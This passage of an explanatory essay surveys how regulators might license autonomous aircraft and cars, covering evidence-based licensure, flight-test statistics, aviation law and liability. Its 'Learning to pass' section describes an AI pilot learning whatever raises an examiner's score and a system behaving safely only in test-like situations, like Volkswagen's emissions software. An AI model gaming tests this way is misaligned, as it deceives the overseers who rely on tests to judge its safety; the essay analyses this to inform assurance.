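The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Department of Defense, has worked out a licensing scheme in more detail. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, argue that testers cannot cover every situation an autonomous system might meet. The problem is worse if the system learns, because it may respond differently to the same input next month. They propose to license such systems as states license drivers, for certain vehicles and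 purposes, on evidence that is sufficient without being conclusive. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The developers state which missions the system will carry out, in which surroundings, and how people will work with it.
2. They turn the requirements into claims, and support each claim with evidence and an argument. For example, the claim that a drone will not hit obstacles depends partly on a claim that it can detect buildings in flight.
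3. They write a separate standard of good behaviour, called a normative oracle, against which to judge the system.
4. They run the system's code in a simulated world, first in parts and then as a whole, and go on to test the physical system. The oracle scores each performance.
5. The authority licenses the system for the missions and conditions in which the evidence is good enough, provided that this limited use is worth having.
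6. Experience in service adds evidence, and the authority widens the licence as its confidence grows.
7. Monitors on board compare the system's decisions with the standard, and a growing mismatch can lead to a recall. The authority also tests the system again after it has learned something or received an upgrade.

Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off its path and make it misjudge its speed through the air and over the ground, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. Its licence could grow in stages:

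| Licence | Wind | Terrain |
|---|---|---|
| First | Light | Flat |
| Later, after a separate assessment | Heavier | Flat |
| Later, after a separate assessment | Light | With tall obstacles |
| Last | Any | Any |

Such a limit works only if the drone, or someone supervising it, can tell when the wind has become too strong. A drone can estimate the wind by comparing its movement through the air with its movement over the ground, but high winds make both estimates worse. The drone may therefore be least able to recognise the limit once it has crossed it. A separate wind measurement from the ground would help.

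Tate and colleagues compare the parts of an oracle to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle can be easier to build than the system it judges because it can use hindsight. Choosing a path through rough ground is hard, but an oracle only has to detect that the vehicle got stuck. A human expert can also act as the oracle, as the safety pilot in effect did on the helicopter flights in California. This lets the scheme examine tacit skill, which the Liverpool formulas cannot do.

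The oracle has to stay separate from the system, and Tate and colleagues show why with a fault on the Boeing 787. The aircraft's developers built their test for misaligned packets of transponder data into the software that handles those packets. They set no new standard for how well this software should work, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

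Under this scheme, Tate and colleagues still want developers to use formal methods wherever they can, and to monitor the system's reasoning as well as its actions. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) explains why with the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. The vehicle may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it, to understand that it cannot drive through one, or to plan a way round. It may also have hit the tree to avoid something worse. A tester who records only the collision cannot tell which of these happened, and so cannot predict what else the vehicle will get wrong. With a neural network, testers would need at least some intermediate results they could interpret, such as a list of the objects it had recognised.

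### Driving tests for driverless cars

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, argue that self-driving cars should also take a licensing test because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so the cars' abilities will vary as people's do. The test would include skills that no American state checks in human applicants, such as recognising a fallen power line or a flooded road. States presumably omit these because all people have them, but a computer might not.

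Sivak and Schoettle also consider graduated licensing, in which young people drive first under supervision, then alone with restrictions, and finally without restrictions. Easy driving prepares a person for harder driving, but it does not prepare a car in the same way, because driving in daylight cannot give a car sensors that work in the dark. Sivak and Schoettle would still accept a provisional licence for a car with known limits. If a manufacturer trusted its car in all conditions except darkness and snow, the car could take a test that left those out and receive a licence that excluded them. After an upgrade, it could take the full test.

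Tate and colleagues widen a licence based on experience, but this does not contradict Sivak and Schoettle's argument. The authority can learn more from experience about what a machine can do, even if the machine itself has learned nothing. With a new human driver, the authority learns more and the driver also improves.

Examiners who test behaviour still have to define good behaviour. Sivak and Schoettle point out that a car joining a motorway at the speed limit can be in danger if everyone else is going faster, and that developers have begun to make cars drive more like people. They ask whether a car should pass the test by obeying the law or by breaking it. The Liverpool group faced the same question when it let its agent turn left.

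A driving test also appeals because the public understands it. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Companies and universities have already staged such exams. *Watch driverless Hyundai take American driving test* describes an accredited examiner assessing a robotaxi by the criteria for human drivers, although the car did not gain a valid licence. For the 2025 Munich motor show, the city's technical university, TUM (2025), offered developers a symbolic licence with publicity. The inspection company DEKRA was to test their driving functions before the event, so most of the evidence of safety would come from DEKRA's tests rather than the ceremony.

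A trial in Berlin came closer to a real examination. In Germany, a self-driving car with no person ready to take over needs technical approval and then separate approval for the area where it will operate. All About Industries (2026) reports that Edgar, a research car from the same university, drove a route through the city three times while three teams of inspectors assessed it independently. They judged it safe and reliable within that area. It still could not have received a regular permit, partly because it had no technical supervision system to let someone monitor it and intervene.

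Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, has called for an American test of basic competence. According to Fortune (2024), he expects companies that are ready for large-scale deployment to pass easily, and accepts that no test could prevent every crash. An easy test can help a regulator reject bad systems, but it does little to distinguish between competent ones.

### What a run of safe flights proves

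Suppose that an agent has the same probability p of a catastrophic failure on every flight, and that one flight does not affect another. The probability of n flights without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after such a run, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 flights without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The 33 successful autonomous landings at Quantico are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 9 per cent.

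The same rule also applies to hours. The table applies it to the limits for equipment failures in aircraft certification. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) also cites the limit for catastrophic failures.

| Severity of failure | Limit | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
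| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 125 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

A single catastrophic failure during the test would raise the required test time from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Flight testing alone can therefore support claims about minor and perhaps major failures, but not about the most severe ones.

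No pilot has ever supplied a proof of correctness, so it would be unfair to demand one from an agent merely because it replaces a pilot. A regulator could ask for evidence that the agent is no worse than people. If human pilots had one fatal accident every 100,000 hours in some kind of flying, 300,000 hours without a fatal accident would be enough. Even this standard can take a long time to meet when people are already fairly safe. AutoVision News reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told American lawmakers it would take a hundred million miles or more to see whether predictions of fewer deaths come true.

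Examiners can learn more from each test hour by choosing difficult situations. If a dangerous situation arose 100 times as often in the test as in service, and nothing else differed, 30 million hours could provide as much evidence as 3 billion. But the examiners would have to know which situations are difficult for the agent. Long experience has taught them this about human pilots, but the test team at Quantico did not foresee that the helicopter's software would be unable to handle desert shrubs and sandbags.

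Unlike a human candidate, software also has the advantage that engineers can copy it. A thousand copies, each flying in a simulator at 100 times normal speed, would complete 3 billion hours in less than three and a half years. But the result would apply only to the simulated world, however many hours the copies flew.

### A test for human candidates

Koopman's *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) accepts that a self-driving car should pass a driving test, but argues that the test proves much less about a car than about a person. It counts the applicant's birth certificate as part of the test, since a 12-year-old who knows every rule and handles a car brilliantly still cannot get a licence. Being 16 is a proxy for abilities that the test does not measure, and a program has no age that could serve the same purpose. These abilities include noticing that something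 is wrong, slowing down when unsure, understanding consequences and improvising when something strange happens.

The driving test covers mostly ordinary driving. Koopman asks how many people had to deal with a burst tyre, failed brakes or a spin during theirs. The practical test for pilots has similar gaps, since the FAA tells examiners to simulate anything that would endanger the flight.

Sivak and Schoettle would test the machine directly for abilities that examiners take for granted in people. That works for abilities somebody thinks to list, such as recognising a flooded road. Koopman would look at how the developers built the system. He treats good engineering practice as the counterpart of a human applicant being 16, and the road test as a check that the engineering worked. A regulator who agrees with him has to examine the developers' methods and the system's design as well as its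 behaviour.

Experience could eventually provide a third answer. Examiners trust a 17-year-old applicant for a pilot certificate partly because people have long experience with 17-year-olds. If thousands of aircraft flew with the same agent for years and met many kinds of surprises, regulators would begin to know what a good test performance by that agent implies. They could not apply this knowledge to a different design without evidence that the two agents behave alike.

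### Learning to pass

The University of Stuttgart's institute of aircraft systems (ILS) has built a flight school for AI pilots around a commercial flight simulator. Its 2026 project outline, *Trusting AI Pilots?*, proposes to train and check them as flying schools train and check people, in addition to the usual software assurance. The researchers write the exercises, which range from basic manoeuvres to complex emergencies, in a machine-readable formal language.

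An electronic flight instructor demonstrates each exercise, and the AI pilot learns by observing and imitating it. An electronic flight examiner then continuously assesses the AI pilot's safety, stability, use of the controls and economy, as well as how closely the aircraft keeps to its limits and how far it achieves the aims of the flight. The examiner calculates the rolling mean and rolling standard deviation of the error, which measure its recent average and how much it varies.

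Both the average error and the standard deviation are necessary. Suppose the target altitude is 3,000 feet. An aircraft that stays at 3,100 feet has an average error of 100 feet and a standard deviation of zero. One that spends half its time at 2,900 feet and half at 3,100 feet has an average error of zero but a standard deviation of 100 feet. An examiner that used only the average would give the second aircraft a perfect score.

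ILS Stuttgart describes the school but gives no scores for an AI pilot, and leaves open whether the method could lead to a licence. Its outline does show how a learning system might end up trained for the examination. The electronic examiner sends its assessments back to the AI pilot, which learns from them by trial and error. The AI pilot will tend to learn whatever raises the score, whether or not it is good flying. For example, if the score does not depend on looking out for other traffic, the training does not reward the AI pilot for looking.

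Human students also prepare for the test, but what they understand usually carries over to other situations. A machine can behave very differently in service than it did in the test. In 2015, American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and fully limited pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers had installed that software deliberately, but a learning system could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it if training rewarded careful flying only in situations that resembled the test.

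A developer can also get a poor agent through the test by trying repeatedly. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. A regulator could guard against this by counting failed attempts and writing new scenarios for every test. If an agent passed 300 new scenarios, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its failure rate in scenarios of that kind. The rule would not support this conclusion if the agent had trained on the scenarios.

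Koopman and his colleague Michael Wagner want self-driving cars to "pass the right tests for the right reason". They recommend building in points where engineers can observe what the system has worked out. An examiner could then tell whether an agent avoided another aircraft because it recognised the aircraft or because it happened to be turning anyway.

The written examination raises the same problem for a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a huge collection of writing. A model might pass the FAA's examination partly because similar questions appeared in its training text. Even a model that answered all 60 questions correctly could still get about 5 per cent of similar questions wrong. A pass would show that the model can answer written questions about flying, but not that it can read the weather from a cockpit or act on a correct answer before the aircraft reaches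 a storm.

A pass in a simulator would be better evidence, because the agent would have to act on what it knew. The result would still apply only to the version of the agent tested, in one simulated aircraft, under the conditions in the test. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so an examiner would need to repeat each scenario many times to estimate how often the agent fails it.

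### When the software changes

A pilot's licence stays valid as long as the pilot meets the recurring requirements. Pilots change gradually, but a software update can change the decisions of an entire fleet overnight. Sivak and Schoettle would require a new test before an upgraded car could use its new abilities. Tate and colleagues would run regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything that used to work.

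Software updates limit what flight hours can prove. If 1,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day and receive new software every 30 days, each version flies 240,000 hours. If no catastrophic failure occurs in that time, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of such failures is one in 80,000 hours, and the count of hours starts again with the next version.

Engineers can reuse evidence gathered before an update only if they can show that the update does not affect it, and to show that they have to look inside the agent. The Liverpool group's repair to its agent's fuel readings was a single instruction that anyone could read, but retraining a neural network may change most of its weights. An update meant to improve the network's performance in fog could also change what it does in clear air, and nobody could rule this out by reading the weights.

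Tate and colleagues warn that if requirements change during development, the developers have to make the change and then earn the licence again, perhaps with different limits. If a system in service has learned something that makes it less dependable, the operator may be able to restore it to the state in which it qualified, which the FAA cannot do with a pilot who has picked up bad habits. The TÜV Association, which represents the German inspection companies, wants every vehicle to have a digital record of its software versions, safety updates and inspections. An inspector could at least use such a record to tell which version the evidence concerned.

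An aircraft can also change without an update, as sensors wear out or parts break. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the aircraft itself should check whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. They call this self-certification, although they do not expect the aircraft to issue itself a new certificate. The agent uses a safety model of the limits and a self model of the aircraft's components and how each should behave.

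In their example, an unmanned aircraft must report its status to the ground at least once a second:

□◇≤1s(send flight status to user)

The self model defines the antenna as working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the health monitoring system detects damage, the agent records the belief that the antenna is not working. The safety monitor infers that the aircraft cannot send and is therefore breaking the requirement, and it alerts the agent.

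This conclusion goes beyond the definition, because an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as not working. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by having the agent investigate next. If only reception has failed, the agent can keep sending its reports and satisfy the requirement. Otherwise it looks for another way to communicate, and in the worst case makes an emergency landing. The monitor's mistake is a safe one, but many such alarms could cause needless landings.

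The method suits components whose correct behaviour can be described. If a sensor should send 20 readings a second and sends only 10, the agent can detect the fault. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor that sends incorrect readings on time is often harder to detect. A neural network that mistakes a tethered balloon for a cloud presents the same difficulty, because its output arrives on time and looks like any other output.

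## Has any regulator accepted an agent in the pilot's place?

As of early December 2026, no regulator was known to have given software a pilot's licence, based on either a proof or a flight test. Several let aircraft fly with no pilot on board, and China's regulator lets one type carry passengers. In these cases the regulator approves the aircraft, the company that operates it, or both.

### A pilot has to be a person

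The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international aviation law, requires the pilot of every aircraft on an international flight to hold a licence. It also forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country unless that country gives special authorisation.

Under ICAO's standards, the pilot in command remains responsible for following the Rules of the Air even when not handling the controls, so using an autopilot transfers none of that responsibility. ICAO defines a remote pilot as a person to whom the operator gives duties essential to the flight. Its standards for a remote pilot licence include a minimum age and a medical assessment, which software could not meet in any ordinary sense.

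In a 2011 circular, ICAO expected that the only uncrewed aircraft able to join ordinary international traffic in the foreseeable future would be remotely piloted ones. The Law Commission describes two newer sets of ICAO standards that were due to apply from 26 November 2026. One covers the airworthiness of remotely piloted aircraft, and the other covers their operation, including collision avoidance, emergency procedures and the data link between pilot and aircraft. Neither set provides for a flight without a remote pilot.

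An agent could therefore do almost all of a pilot's work and still hold neither role. British law uses similar definitions. In the glossary to its 2024 consultation, the Law Commission describes both the pilot and the remote pilot as a "person".

### Supervising an aircraft that flies itself

The Law Commission's final report recommends keeping the British definition of a remote pilot, under which someone who monitors an aircraft without ever touching the controls is still its remote pilot, as long as they can change its course at any time.

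Some people in the industry wanted a new legal role, the flight supervisor, for a person who oversees several aircraft at once. The Commission rejected this for now, partly because such a person could override the aircraft and so would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot. It recommends clarifying in law that one person can be the pilot of several aircraft, if the Civil Aviation Authority allows such operations. The Authority would set the maximum number of aircraft case by case.

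On passenger flights, the remote pilot would need a licence and take on the duties of an airline captain. They would be legally responsible for checking that the aircraft is airworthy and properly loaded, even if ground staff did the work. Flying while impaired by drink or drugs would be a crime.

This arrangement always leaves someone to hold responsible, but that person may have little control. In the head-on encounter described earlier, the two aircraft would meet about 37 seconds after the sensor detected the intruder. A remote pilot in charge of ten aircraft might spend much of that time working out which one needed help. In practice, the agent would then make the decision for which the remote pilot is held responsible.

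British law also does not address aircraft that switch between remote piloting and autonomy during a flight. The Commission lacked the evidence to recommend allowing this. If the government allows it, the Commission wants the rules to state who is responsible before, during and after the switch.

A broken data link raises a similar problem. The definition requires the remote pilot to be able to intervene "at any time", but they cannot do so while the link is down. The consultation's definition of an autonomous aircraft refers to the normal course of its operation, so the law would probably still treat the aircraft as remotely piloted during a brief failure, even though only the agent could act.

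### Turning the pilot's duties into design requirements

British drone law divides operations by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Autonomous flights are possible in the specific category, where the Civil Aviation Authority approves each kind of operation, and in the certified category, which includes carrying passengers. If a flight in the specific category has no remote pilot, the operator must currently assign the remote pilot's duties to someone else. The Law Commission thinks this is difficult because the duties include avoiding collisions, which nobody else is in a position to do.

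It recommends that the operator should instead have to use an aircraft capable of doing the following:

- comply with the limits and conditions of its authorisation, and with the operator's procedures;
- avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft;
- discontinue the flight when continuing may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property;
- obey the restrictions on particular areas of airspace;
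- keep away from emergency response work unless it has permission to be there.

Of all the official proposals, this comes closest to the Liverpool idea. It turns duties written for a pilot into requirements for the machine. Some, such as airspace restrictions, would be fairly easy to translate into formulas. The duty to discontinue a dangerous flight calls for much the same judgment as the FAA's diversion task. The Commission does not specify how a manufacturer should prove that an aircraft meets these requirements, so a model check could form part of the evidence. But the legal duty would fall on the operator, who must choose a suitable aircraft, and the agent would have no legal status of its own.

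No operating rules exist yet for autonomous flights in the certified category. The Commission considers giving the pilot's duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a flight supervisor who could not intervene in the flight. It makes no formal recommendation but generally favours the operator, because one organisation would then be responsible for the safety of the whole operation and could delegate the practical work.

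### Human rules for machines

The Rules of the Air present a harder problem because they were written on the assumption that a pilot is on board. The Law Commission's 2024 consultation listed three options: amend the existing rules, apply only those that suit the aircraft, or write a new set for remotely piloted and autonomous flight.

The final report keeps the second option for now, under which the Authority decides which rules apply to each operation. The Commission considers this workable while uncrewed aircraft fly mostly in reserved airspace. For the longer term, it notes that some rules translate fairly easily for automated systems, but that many rely on human judgement, a pilot's discretion or spoken communication. It considers those rules incompatible with fully autonomous flight. The Liverpool group had the same difficulty with phrases such as "reasonably practicable", but tried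 to work around it by choosing rules it could simplify. The Commission recommends that the government set up a forum of regulators, companies and other airspace users, which could advise the government on how the rules should change but could not change the law itself.

The Commission explains that British regulations apply the "applicable" parts of three existing airworthiness regulations to uncrewed aircraft, but that nobody has settled which parts these are. It expects ICAO's new standards to solve much of this problem for remotely piloted aircraft. It considers the existing framework adequate for less advanced uses of artificial intelligence. More advanced uses may need a new framework, but the Commission makes no recommendation because it does not expect regulators to approve such uses for at least ten years.

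It describes a general standard of equivalent safety: an autonomous aircraft must not pose greater risks to people, property or other airspace users than a crewed aircraft doing the same kind of flying. Like the British guidance of 2010, this standard compares the aircraft's risks with those of a crewed one, but it does not require the aircraft to behave like one.

None of these recommendations is law. The Law Commission's impact assessment classes the reform as primary legislation, so it would need an Act of Parliament. The government was due to give an interim response within six months of publication, by 20 November 2026, and a full response within a year. It had apparently published neither by early December. According to the Department for Transport's *New laws set to modernise aviation and better protect passengers*, the Civil Aviation Bill, which was before Parliament during 2026,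 would let the Authority make safety rules faster, but the bill is not a response to the Commission.

### American drones without licensed pilots

The FAA has proposed dropping the pilot's licence requirement for some flights. The operator of a small commercial drone in the United States currently needs a remote pilot certificate, which requires a written test but no flight test. Most drones must also stay within sight of the pilot or a team of observers unless the FAA grants an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

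Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including their load, flying no higher than 400 feet to deliver packages, survey land or treat crops. A company with a small, low-risk operation would need a permit, while a company with larger, heavier or faster drones would need an operating certificate. For a certificate, the FAA would review the company more thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system.

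The proposal would create two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* says flight coordinators would be used only "as needed". Neither job would require a pilot certificate, but both would require suitable knowledge and training. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a "corporate responsibility model", because the organisation, rather than any individual, is responsible for safety and compliance.

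A flight coordinator who can change a drone's course would therefore count as a remote pilot in Britain but as an employee of an approved company in the United States.

The drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate either. Manufacturers would test them against standards agreed by the industry, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the results. The evidence might be much simpler than an airliner requires, but the drones would be light, fly low and carry nobody. The FAA would restrict them more tightly over densely populated areas and forbid flights over large outdoor crowds.

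One part of the proposal would change the Rules of the Air to accommodate the drones. They would give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically. But Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that a crewed aircraft without such equipment would sometimes have to give way to the drone, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

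A human pilot has to look out for every aircraft, whether or not it is broadcasting. The FAA describes drones that can automatically detect and avoid "cooperating" aircraft, but they may be unable to avoid aircraft that aren't broadcasting. Under the proposed rule, they wouldn't have to. The pilot of the other aircraft would have to avoid the drone instead, and may find a small one very hard to see. The FAA has therefore proposed to adjust the rules, while the Liverpool group tested its agent against the existing Rules of the Air.

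The dispute over this change has contributed to the delay. The FAA missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that an executive order had set for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026). In January the agency had reopened the public consultation on right of way and position broadcasting. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July, but Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, notes that the text was not public. Ryan reported on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, that the review was still going on. The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal on licensing or right of way.

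Until then, the FAA gives permission to individual companies. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that Skyways received a waiver to fly its autonomous V2 aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell oil platform. The flight includes a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery. The waiver covers only particular operations and does not approve the V2's software to act as a pilot elsewhere.

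### Machine learning as aircraft equipment

European regulators have concentrated on software that learns from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts artificial intelligence into three levels according to how the work is shared:

- **Level 1** assists a person, for example by pointing out traffic in a camera image.
- **Level 2** works with a person as part of a team.
- **Level 3** makes decisions and acts with much greater independence, and at its most advanced no person can override it.

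In November 2025, EASA published draft guidance on trustworthy artificial intelligence and invited comments until February 2026. In the draft, EASA asks developers to analyse what the system will do and what could go wrong, control the quality of the data and training, design for the people who will use the system, and reduce any remaining risk. The draft covers the first two of EASA's AI levels, but an agent that replaced the pilot would belong to Level 3, which EASA has left for later.

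The draft is also of little help in certifying a hand-written agent such as the Liverpool Executive, because most of its detailed requirements concern data and training, and the Executive has neither. The Executive's developers would have to rely mainly on existing guidance for aircraft software, including the supplement on formal methods.

The American industry body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a more detailed standard for machine learning together since 2019. SAE plans to publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. It deals with models that engineers train before approval and then freeze, so it would not cover an agent that kept learning in service.

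Under ordinary software standards, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement. That works poorly for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect an aircraft at 20,000 feet". The draft standard therefore treats the training data as part of the specification. Engineers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent them, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. If regulators accept the standard, manufacturers could use it to help certify equipment, but meeting it would not establish whether that equipment could take a pilot's place.

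The FAA objects more directly to comparing software with people. Its 2024 roadmap for the safety of artificial intelligence lists "avoid personification" among its principles, because treating software as if it were human can obscure the responsibility of the people who design and use it. This counts against giving an agent a licence in its own name, but not against the weaker Liverpool claim, since an engineer can test software against a pilot's duties without treating it as a person.

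### Emergency automatic landing

The nearest thing to an agent in a pilot's place on ordinary crewed aircraft is a system for when the pilot collapses. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop with six seats. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then works roughly as follows:

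1. It compares the airports within reach, taking into account distance, fuel, runway length, terrain, wind and weather.
2. It chooses one and plans a route to it.
3. It broadcasts the emergency and its intentions by radio, and tells the passengers what is happening.
4. It flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

Choosing the airport is a real piloting decision, much like the diversion task in the practical test, but Autoland gets unusual help with it. Autoland doesn't negotiate with controllers or understand their replies, so they have to move other traffic out of its way and keep the runway clear. Every aircraft can expect such special treatment in an emergency, but the British guidance of 2010 would not have let an unmanned aircraft rely on it.

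The FAA approved Autoland as equipment that is part of the aircraft's design. It did not license Autoland as a pilot, and the passenger who presses the button doesn't need a licence either. Autoland also faces an easier comparison than an agent that flies every day, because the alternative to using it is usually an aircraft that nobody on board can fly.

Suppose a pilot flying alone collapses once in every million flight hours, and the system fails in one of every 100 landings. These collapses would then lead to one crash in every 100 million flight hours, compared with perhaps 100 without the system. If an agent with the same failure rate made every landing, it would crash once in every 100 flights. The same software could therefore greatly improve safety as emergency equipment but be unacceptable as a replacement for the pilot.

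The first reported use of Garmin's Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically when the pressure fell too low. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. Garmin called this the first emergency in which the system controlled the aircraft from activation to landing.

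The automated radio message announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had remained conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. Autoland had inferred their condition from the cabin pressure, a cautious assumption that was wrong. The flight showed that the system could complete a landing in a real emergency, but the software was not acting alone, because both pilots were watching and could have switched it off.

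### Passengers without a pilot

China has gone furthest in approving aircraft to carry passengers without a pilot on board. In October 2023 its regulator certified the design of the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft with two seats and no pilot controls. In March 2025 the regulator issued operating certificates to two companies that planned to use the aircraft for short sightseeing flights.

The EH216-S flies itself along routes that people set in advance, and ground staff supervise it. It therefore doesn't have to make many of the decisions that the Liverpool Executive makes, such as which route to accept. British law would also class it as remotely piloted if the ground staff can change its course at any time. The Chinese approval still shows that a regulator can allow passengers to fly with no pilot on board without first deciding whether software can hold a pilot's licence.

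None of the routes described here licenses an agent. They differ in what the regulator approves and in who can step in.

| Route | What the regulator approves | Who can intervene in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted passenger flights, as the Law Commission recommends | The aircraft, the operator and the remote pilot | The remote pilot |
| Autonomous drone flights, as the Law Commission recommends | The operation, using an aircraft that can meet the listed duties | Nobody |
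| Part 108, as proposed | The operator, and the aircraft's compliance with industry standards | A flight coordinator |
| EASA's draft guidance and ED-324 | Equipment that contains machine learning | Usually the crew |
| Garmin Autoland | Equipment | The pilot, if able |
| EHang EH216-S | The aircraft and the operator | Staff on the ground |

### Who answers when the agent errs?

Withdrawing approval from an agent would protect the public at least as well as revoking a careless pilot's licence, because it would stop every copy at once. But an agent has no career or liberty to lose, so penalties can only deter the people who design, sell or operate it.

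With the Boeing 737 MAX, it was far easier to withdraw the design than to hold any one person responsible, even though the software was much simpler than an agent. On each of two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a single faulty sensor led flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

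The Law Commission explains that airlines are strictly liable if passengers die or are injured, and that an aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, is strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. Victims can therefore claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The Commission expects these rules to work for autonomous aircraft too, although some people it consulted thought the minimum payments for passengers might become too low.

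Claims against manufacturers are less certain. A claimant can sue for negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Commission thinks both areas of law need review in light of artificial intelligence. It began a separate project on product liability in 2025. This will also matter to operators, because an operator who has paid compensation for an agent's mistake may want to recover the money from the company that wrote the software.

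Criminal liability is harder to establish when nobody intended what an autonomous system did. The Commission recommends making it an offence to deploy an autonomous system in order to send false information that endangers an aircraft, even if the person did not devise the exact message. That offence relies on the person's intent to deceive. If an agent turns the wrong way because of a plan that its programmers wrote in good faith, a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company had broken a duty of their own, such as the duty to use a suitable aircraft.

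Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a self-driving vehicle but does not license its software as a driver. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", as Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains. This standard is higher than that of the average driver. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* lists immunity for drivers and new regulated bodies among the Act's provisions. One of these bodies, the authorised self-driving entity, is usually the manufacturer or software developer and must answer for how the vehicle drives. Many of the provisions were not yet in force in 2026.

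Investigators need to find out what went wrong, whoever is responsible. The Law Commission recommends compulsory flight data recorders for autonomous drones and passenger aircraft. If the recorder on an aircraft with a BDI agent also stored the agent's beliefs, goals and chosen plans, this would help a court decide whether the company that supplied the sensor or the one that programmed the agent was responsible.
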